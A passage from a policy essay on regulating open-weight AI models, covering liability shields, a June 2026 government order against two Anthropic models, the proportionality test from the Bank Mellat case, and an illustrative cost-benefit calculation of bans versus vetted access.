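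Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in property damage. The bill's liability shield would therefore cover the worst disasters but not the hospital attack. A developer that had been careless but not reckless could owe damages to one injured patient and nothing to the victims of an attack that killed 100 people. The bill would encourage disclosure, but that benefit does not justify denying those victims damages.

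The federal RISE Act would shield developers from liability mainly for AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, who would remain liable to their own patients and clients. VentureBeat reports that a developer would have to publish its model's training data sources, known failures and instructions, and update this information within 30 days of finding a new flaw. An open-weight developer could publish the update but couldn't make sure people running old copies read it.

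The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour that would protect leading American laboratories from antitrust law but not from victims' claims. The laboratories want to cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models, without being accused of collusion. In return for the safe harbour, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation. Such releases are now voluntary and irregular, so companies can't plan around them and often build on Chinese models.

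This could improve accountability, because outsiders could examine more American models and an American victim would find it easier to sue a developer in California than one in Beijing. But the schedule puts pressure on evaluators. A laboratory that had promised a model by March would want its evaluator to finish by then, and nobody could reverse the release if the evaluator made a mistake.

This objection is serious for models near the frontier but much weaker for older ones that add little to what people can already download. The government could therefore limit scheduled releases to models no more dangerous than the best existing open ones. It should also make sure that passing an evaluation doesn't excuse a developer from paying for harm it should have foreseen.

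### When the government restricts a model

Companies that lose a model because of a mistaken restriction usually can't claim their losses from the government. US law generally bars damages claims over officials' discretionary decisions, even when they abuse that discretion. Rules about how officials reach and explain a decision therefore matter more. The order that shut down Anthropic's Fable and Mythos in June 2026 met none of the basic requirements of such rules.

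| An accountable restriction needs | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Published reasons**, naming the danger and the law that the government relies on | Commerce published neither the order nor its reasons |
| **A technical basis**, including tests that compare the model with others | An official later cited a government evaluation, which the public has not seen |
| **A deadline**, after which the order ends unless the government renews it | The order was to last until Commerce sent another letter |
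| **An appeal** to someone independent who can decide quickly | The letters that eased and ended the order provided no appeal, and the one known lawsuit ended without a ruling |

At first, even specialists could only guess at the order's legal basis. Just Security inferred that it was probably the Export Control Reform Act, partly because the press had reported that the Commerce Secretary issued the order. That law exempts most export decisions from the ordinary process for challenging federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the Commerce Department's powers, but those claims are harder to win.

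Officials could defend some of this secrecy. Describing the bypass might have helped attackers, and waiting for a hearing might have left a dangerous model online. Commerce also keeps its letters about chip sales private, but this letter cut off every foreigner, not just a few customers. Just Security suggests that Commerce publish the nature of the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other models were likely to have the same weakness. Commerce could have done this without explaining how to carry out the bypass.

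Silence also made it impossible to rule out a worse motive. In February the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and some observers suspected the administration of singling it out. Nobody has proved this, but a published comparison with other companies' models would have helped address the suspicion.

Just Security adds that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no alternative to private orders against individual companies. A statute could instead let an emergency order take effect immediately but require the department to give the company its evidence within two days and publish a summary within a week. The order would lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. On that timetable, the government would have had until 26 June, the day it first eased its order, to convince a judge to extend it.

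## Weighing safety against the other values

A restriction can do more harm than good even if the government publishes its reasons, meets every deadline and allows an appeal. Courts in Britain, Canada and much of Europe have a standard check for this, the proportionality test, in which they consider whether a measure's benefits justify the limits it puts on people's rights. American courts use other tests, but an American regulator could usefully apply the proportionality test.

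### The four steps

UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) gives the test as Lord Reed, a judge of Britain's Supreme Court, stated it:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to the aim?
3. Could the government have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Does the benefit the measure will actually produce outweigh its effects on the people it restricts?

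Measures usually pass the first two steps easily. Preventing mass deaths is an important aim, and a measure passes the second step if it logically furthers that aim. A ban on one model could still fail the second step if an equally dangerous one were free to download.

The third step is harder. A regulator that wants to ban the publication of weights has to explain why vetted access or a short delay wouldn't be enough. But judges can't insist on the mildest measure anyone could imagine. The blog quotes the American judge Harry Blackmun, who thought that any judge with some imagination could almost always think of a slightly less drastic measure. Lord Reed added that this is especially easy for a judge who ignores cost and practicalities. For example, vetted access might need a secure computing centre that nobody has built yet.

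Courts also apply the test more strictly to some rights than to others. British judges have accepted fairly weak evidence for public-health restrictions on selling cigarettes, but they examine limits on personal liberty much more closely. They might likewise accept weaker evidence for restricting a company that releases weights to win customers than for restricting a scientist who publishes a model with a paper.

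EU law has a shorter version of the test, which binds the EU's own institutions. If the European Commission ordered a provider to withdraw a model under the AI Act, the order would have to be appropriate, no more burdensome than necessary, and proportionate to its aim.

### An Iranian bank in London

In October 2009 the British Treasury ordered every financial firm in the country to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The bank challenged the order, and in 2013 the UK Supreme Court cancelled it by five votes to four (*Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)*). Nobody doubted that the aim was important, but the majority called it arbitrary and irrational to single out one bank when the risk came with banking in general and comparable banks could carry on.

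The June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos has the same weakness, if Anthropic is right that several less capable models could do what the reported bypass made Fable do. A British court would have asked the government why it chose these two models. The government could have borrowed the minority's argument that ministers deserve wide latitude on national security and had good reasons for not acting against every Iranian bank. Lord Reed's four-step test makes a government explain its decision, but judges can still disagree about the result. All nine judges accepted the test, and Lord Reed himself was one of the four who would have upheld the order against the bank.

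### A six-month ban in figures

The last two steps require a comparison between options. Suppose, with entirely invented figures, that a government is considering a six-month ban on publishing the weights of one new model. It can estimate the benefit like this:

harm averted = *p* × *L* × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *d*) × *t*

This adapts the earlier estimate, which was for frequent crimes, to a single rare disaster.

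- *p* is the yearly chance that someone uses the released model to cause a major incident, here 2 per cent.
- *L* is the loss from such an incident, here $50 billion.
- *s* is the share of misusers who have an equally good alternative, here 60 per cent.
- *d* is the share of the others who get the model in spite of the ban, here 30 per cent.
- *t* is the length of the ban in years, here one half.

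A 2 per cent annual chance of losing $50 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion a year. People who would misuse the model and have no equal alternative account for 40 per cent of this, or $400 million. The ban stops 70 per cent of them, so it prevents an expected $280 million of harm a year, or $140 million over six months.

Suppose the ban costs $200 million. Of this, $120 million is savings that businesses lose, at $20 million a month, and $80 million comes from delayed research, lost sales and enforcement. The ban then does $60 million more harm than good. It would break even if *p* were about 2.9 per cent.

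Vetted access might keep 80 per cent of the benefit, averting $112 million of harm, and cost only $60 million because many lawful users could still work with the model. The net gain would be $52 million. The 80 per cent is optimistic but possible. With the 50 laboratories and the monthly leak risk from the earlier example, leaks would on average remove about 14 per cent of the six months' protection.

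The result depends heavily on *s*. If no misuser had an equal alternative, the ban would avert $350 million of harm and be worth its cost.

| Option | Share of misusers with an alternative | Harm averted | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 60% | $140 million | $200 million | −$60 million |
| Vetted access | 60% | $112 million | $60 million | +$52 million |
| Ban | None | $350 million | $200 million | +$150 million |
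| Vetted access | None | $280 million | $60 million | +$220 million |

Vetted access still does better than the ban when *s* is zero. The ban costs $140 million more and adds only the last fifth of the protection, so it is the better choice only if a full ban would avert more than $700 million of harm. That requires a *p* above 4 per cent when *s* is zero, and above 10 per cent when *s* is 60 per cent. The third step of the test matters because a government that compared the ban only with doing nothing would miss the advantage of vetted access.

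The value of *s* depends mostly on what other developers have released. If an American model is about as dangerous as the best open Chinese models, *s* is high for an American ban on it. If the American model can do something dangerous that none of the Chinese models can, *s* is close to zero.

Lawful users have alternatives too, which lowers the ban's cost. Suppose the $200 million counts only the 40 per cent of lawful users who have no equally good alternative. If nobody had an alternative, the ban would cost $500 million and avert $350 million, so again it would not be worth having. When both groups have alternatives to the same extent, *s* doesn't affect whether the ban is worth having.

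A ban therefore works best when lawful users have an alternative that misusers lack. Hosted models are often such an alternative, since they will help an accountant but are supposed to refuse a ransomware gang. (They were a poor one for Hugging Face's security team in July 2026.)

A regulator also has to avoid counting the availability of other models twice. If its estimate of *p* is already a marginal risk, measured against those models, it should leave *s* out.

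### What the calculation leaves out

The least reliable figure is *p*. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made one of the most careful attempts to estimate a similar number, the yearly chance that one person or a very small group would deliberately start an epidemic. Righetti combined estimates of how many people could make a virus, how many would try, how often an attack would spread and how many people would die. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent if AI systems became good enough to coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody added safeguards. This would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at about $100 billion.

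That is a hundred times the $1 billion in the invented case. But it describes what AI in general might do, and one release would be responsible for only part of it. The estimate is also extremely uncertain. The 90 per cent range for the higher figure is 0.15 to 13 per cent. If *p* in the invented case could be anywhere in that range, the six-month ban could avert between $10 million and $910 million of harm. A government that reported only the middle of the range would leave out how uncertain the estimate is.

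An average is also a poor measure of how bad the worst case is. The ban in the example costs $200 million and removes a 0.28 per cent chance of losing $50 billion. Households often pay more for fire insurance than they can expect to get back, because they couldn't cope with losing the house, and a government might reasonably do the same. This argument is fairly weak for a loss of $50 billion, which is under 0.2 per cent of what the United States produces in a year, but much stronger for an epidemic that could kill millions.

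The calculation also gives a dollar the same weight whoever loses it, although the people who gain from a release are often not the ones who would suffer from an attack. A government could add up the gains and losses for each group separately and ask whether those who gain could compensate those who lose, though they couldn't compensate people who are killed.

Some rights aren't supposed to be weighed against other benefits at all. A ban on models that criticize the government would be wrong even if it saved money. Rights can also protect the people a model might harm, who might object that nobody may risk their lives to make software cheaper. The fourth step of the proportionality test takes into account how severely a measure affects a right, so a restriction can fail even if its benefits are greater in dollars. American law goes further for some kinds of speech, such as research papers,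 and wouldn't allow a ban on publishing them just because the ban did more good than harm on average.

### Precaution and the value of waiting

The calculation also leaves out that a government can reverse a ban but not a release. This is the main reason for precaution, which means acting against a serious danger before the evidence is complete. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, they should not postpone cost-effective measures because they lack full scientific certainty.

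Özcan and colleagues apply similar reasoning to open weights. They accept that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open model, but they don't think this shows that such models are safe. They warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. Mark and Scher add that governments usually act too late. The United States, for example, created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to the 1956 collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon. Regulators could learn from that crash and make later flights safer, but the weights of a dangerous model would still be available after its release.

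A variation on the invented case shows how valuable waiting can be. Suppose officials think the model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, with a *p* of 20 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance of adding no danger. The average *p* is still 2 per cent. Also suppose that an equally capable open model will appear in six months, so only those six months matter. The developer can publish now, or the government can hold the weights for one month while testers find out which kind of model it is.

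| Decision | Average net benefit over six months |
|---|---|
| Ban for all six months | $0 |
| Publish at once | $60 million |
| Hold for a month, with a test that is always right | $150 million |
| Hold for a month, with a test that misses half of dangerous models | $100 million |
| Hold for a month and learn nothing | $50 million |

Publishing at once brings $200 million of benefits and $140 million of expected harm. Delaying release by a month gives up a sixth of the benefits, but it gives the government time to test the model, then withhold it if it is dangerous and release it if it is harmless. The delay is then worth $90 million, minus the cost of the test. Even a test that misses half of dangerous models is worth waiting for. But if nobody tests the model during the month, the delay loses $10 million.

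Waiting is worthwhile because released weights cannot be recalled. A provider could instead launch the same model as a hosted service, test it during the first month and switch it off if it proved dangerous. If hosted use brought the same benefits and risks, this approach would be worth $160 million on average, slightly more than waiting. Precaution is therefore a stronger reason to hold back weights than to hold back a hosted model.

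Testing can change people's minds about how much AI models help novices. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt three tasks related to making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models from mid-2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and skilled forecasters to predict the results. The typical forecast was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent, so the AI models gave no measurable help.

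The forecasters had also estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a two-hundredfold difference. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the results and one another's forecasts, the range was much narrower and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The result is now out of date, because the models of late 2026 are far more capable. The trial also took eight weeks, and open models lag behind closed ones in hacking by only four to seven months. Regulators would have to begin trials like this while a model is still hosted.

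Precaution doesn't automatically favour a ban. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2015) found no agreed definition of the precautionary principle, and reported that most experts don't think it calls for specific measures such as bans. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) says that not acting is sometimes right. When a government acts, the Commission wants it to start from a scientific evaluation, examine the costs of acting and not acting, treat comparable cases alike and review the measure later. A total ban may be out of proportion to a potential risk, though in some cases it is the only possible response.

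Restricting a model also carries uncertain dangers. Defenders who lose a model they need might fail to stop an attack they would otherwise have stopped, and nobody can be sure in advance how likely that is. Anyone who cites precaution only against releasing models ignores this risk. A mistaken restriction is easier to correct than a mistaken release because a government can lift it, although lifting it doesn't undo the harm done in the meantime.

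Monitoring open models, as NTIA recommended in 2024, is a middle course. According to NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, monitoring allows time to hire experts and more precisely targeted measures, but it is expensive for the government and makes intrusive demands on companies. Monitoring keeps the benefits of release, but what officials learn after a model is published can help them only with later models.

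### Buytaert's two questions

On dri.es, Buytaert sets a much higher bar for blocking a release. A government would need clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Even then, he would block it only if product safeguards and rules on use couldn't prevent the danger in time.

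The two questions cover most of the terms in the calculation. The first is about *p*, *L* and *s*, and the second is about *s* and *d*. In the invented case, the ban would stop 70 per cent of the misusers who have no alternative, so it would probably pass the second question. It would have trouble passing the first, because the release adds only 0.8 percentage points to the yearly chance of an incident. If *s* were zero, the release would add 2 points and the ban would be easier to justify. Buytaert's test and the calculation therefore support the same conclusion here, although he doesn't ask what would be lost under the ban.

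For the first question, the fair comparison is between the open model and closed models with their safeguards on, since that is how most criminals can use them. A government that compared the open model with what the best closed model can do without safeguards would almost never find that a release made harm much easier.

There are good reasons to set a high bar for restricting a model. If an imagined disaster were enough, officials could block any model they disliked, since they can always imagine one. Companies that sell closed models might encourage them to do so. The Commission warns in its guidelines against using precaution as disguised protectionism, and a ban on Chinese open models that exempted equally dangerous American ones would look a lot like that.

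Buytaert's demand for clear evidence fits badly with his view that a release could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. In the variation with a 10 per cent chance of danger, nobody has clear evidence either way, so his standard would let the developer publish at once, and the public would lose the $90 million benefit of a month of testing. He still demands less than the signatories of the July letter that Microsoft published, because he would accept evidence of what a model can do even if nobody had misused it yet.

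The amount of evidence a government needs could instead depend on how long it wants to hold a model. A worrying test result should be enough to justify a hold of a few weeks, which does little harm and can produce the missing evidence. A six-month ban should need clear evidence on both of Buytaert's questions. Officials could then use precaution where it is most useful, to allow time for a test, but could not keep a model off the market on suspicion alone.

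Even a long ban only gives a government time to prepare. Just Security similarly argues that export controls can delay a rival but are unlikely to succeed by themselves when developers worldwide share and adapt models. Before imposing a ban, a government should be able to say who will use the extra months and for what, such as repairing software or stockpiling vaccines.

### Consulting the people affected

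In the Bank Mellat case the judges also ruled, by six votes to three, that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before issuing the order. They made an exception for cases where consultation would be impractical or would defeat the order's purpose. Consulting Bank Mellat would not have defeated the purpose, because the bank could rearrange its affairs just as easily after the order as before it. A developer that hears about a possible ban, however, could publish the weights the same evening, so the government should impose a short hold first and consult while it lasts. This danger is much smaller for a hosted model, so the government usually has less reason not to consult the provider first.

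The Commission recommends involving everyone with an interest, not just the developer, as early and as far as is reasonably possible. Different groups have different information relevant to weighing safety against the other values.

| What the regulator needs to know | Whom to ask | Why to be careful |
|---|---|---|
| Chance and size of an incident | Testers, specialists in the threat, forecasters | They disagree widely |
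| Misusers' alternatives | Police, security companies | They mostly see attackers who were caught or noticed |
| Access in spite of a ban | Model hubs, cloud companies | They may earn money from wide distribution |
| Cost to lawful users | Hospitals, researchers, small developers | They have a reason to overstate their losses |

An open invitation to comment won't reach everyone a restriction would affect. NTIA's study cites many comments from AI companies, research groups and civil liberties advocates, who follow such consultations and have staff to write replies. A small hospital that might be attacked, or might depend on a free model, probably doesn't know about the consultation. A regulator could learn more about hospitals by telephoning a random sample of 50 than by reading a hundred prepared statements.

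Experts need a more structured method because they influence one another. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on using language models for risk estimates, describes the usual one, the Delphi method, which the research organization RAND developed in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same evidence and privately gives a probability with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the answers, and the experts can revise theirs in the next round without having to contradict a famous colleague in public.

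How the regulator combines the experts' estimates can decide the outcome. Suppose three experts estimate *p* at 0.1, 2 and 10 per cent. At the median of 2 per cent, the hypothetical ban loses $60 million, but at the mean of about 4 per cent it gains about $82 million. The mean is the right choice for calculating an expected loss if each expert is equally likely to be right, but it lets one very worried expert determine the result. The regulator should publish every estimate with its reasons, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

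Experts can also be wrong in the same direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected that AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on this written test, but overestimated how much it would help novices with lab work in the Active Site trial. Where regulators can test something, they should do that instead of relying on expert opinion.

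### Review dates and conditions for lifting a restriction

The order against Bank Mellat would have lapsed after 28 days if Parliament hadn't approved it. The European Commission, by contrast, would set no fixed end date for a precautionary measure and would keep it in place for as long as the evidence is incomplete and the risk seems too high.

The Commission's approach makes sense for a chemical that scientists may need ten years to study, but it works less well for an AI model, which may have an equally capable open rival within months. It could also leave a restriction in place indefinitely if nobody did the research. The Commission answers that a government can make the producer responsible for supplying the evidence, and EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* adds that this has to be decided case by case. A developer can test its own model, but outsiders need access to check the results.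 A complete ban can therefore block the research that would show whether it is still necessary, which is another reason to prefer vetted access.

A restriction on a model should have both an expiry date and conditions for ending it sooner. In the invented case, the government could let the order lapse after three months unless an official renewed it with new evidence, and end it earlier if one of these things happened:

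- **An equal open model appears.** With the other figures unchanged, the ban is worth its cost only while fewer than about 43 per cent of misusers have an equal alternative. For vetted access the limit is about 79 per cent. The government could therefore replace the ban with vetted access first and lift that later.
- **Tests show less danger than officials feared**, even in versions that someone has fine-tuned to be harmful.
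- **Defences improve.** The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. This fell to 0.4 per cent if developers also kept the weights closed and protected their models against bypasses, and if the law made companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. The experts judged these measures together, so it isn't clear how much the closed weights contributed. If the screening did most of the work, a government that introduced it could relax the limits on weights.
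- **The costs turn out much higher than expected**, for example because hospitals can't find a replacement.

Automatic expiry is riskier for weights than it was for a bank. If the Treasury had missed its deadline, it could have issued a new order the next day, but if a regulator misses a deadline for an open-weight model, the developer may publish the weights on Hugging Face that evening. The law could reduce this risk by requiring the developer to give seven days' notice before publishing. Expiry is still worth having, because officials who believe a model is dangerous will probably renew the order on time, and without a deadline they would have little reason to review the order.
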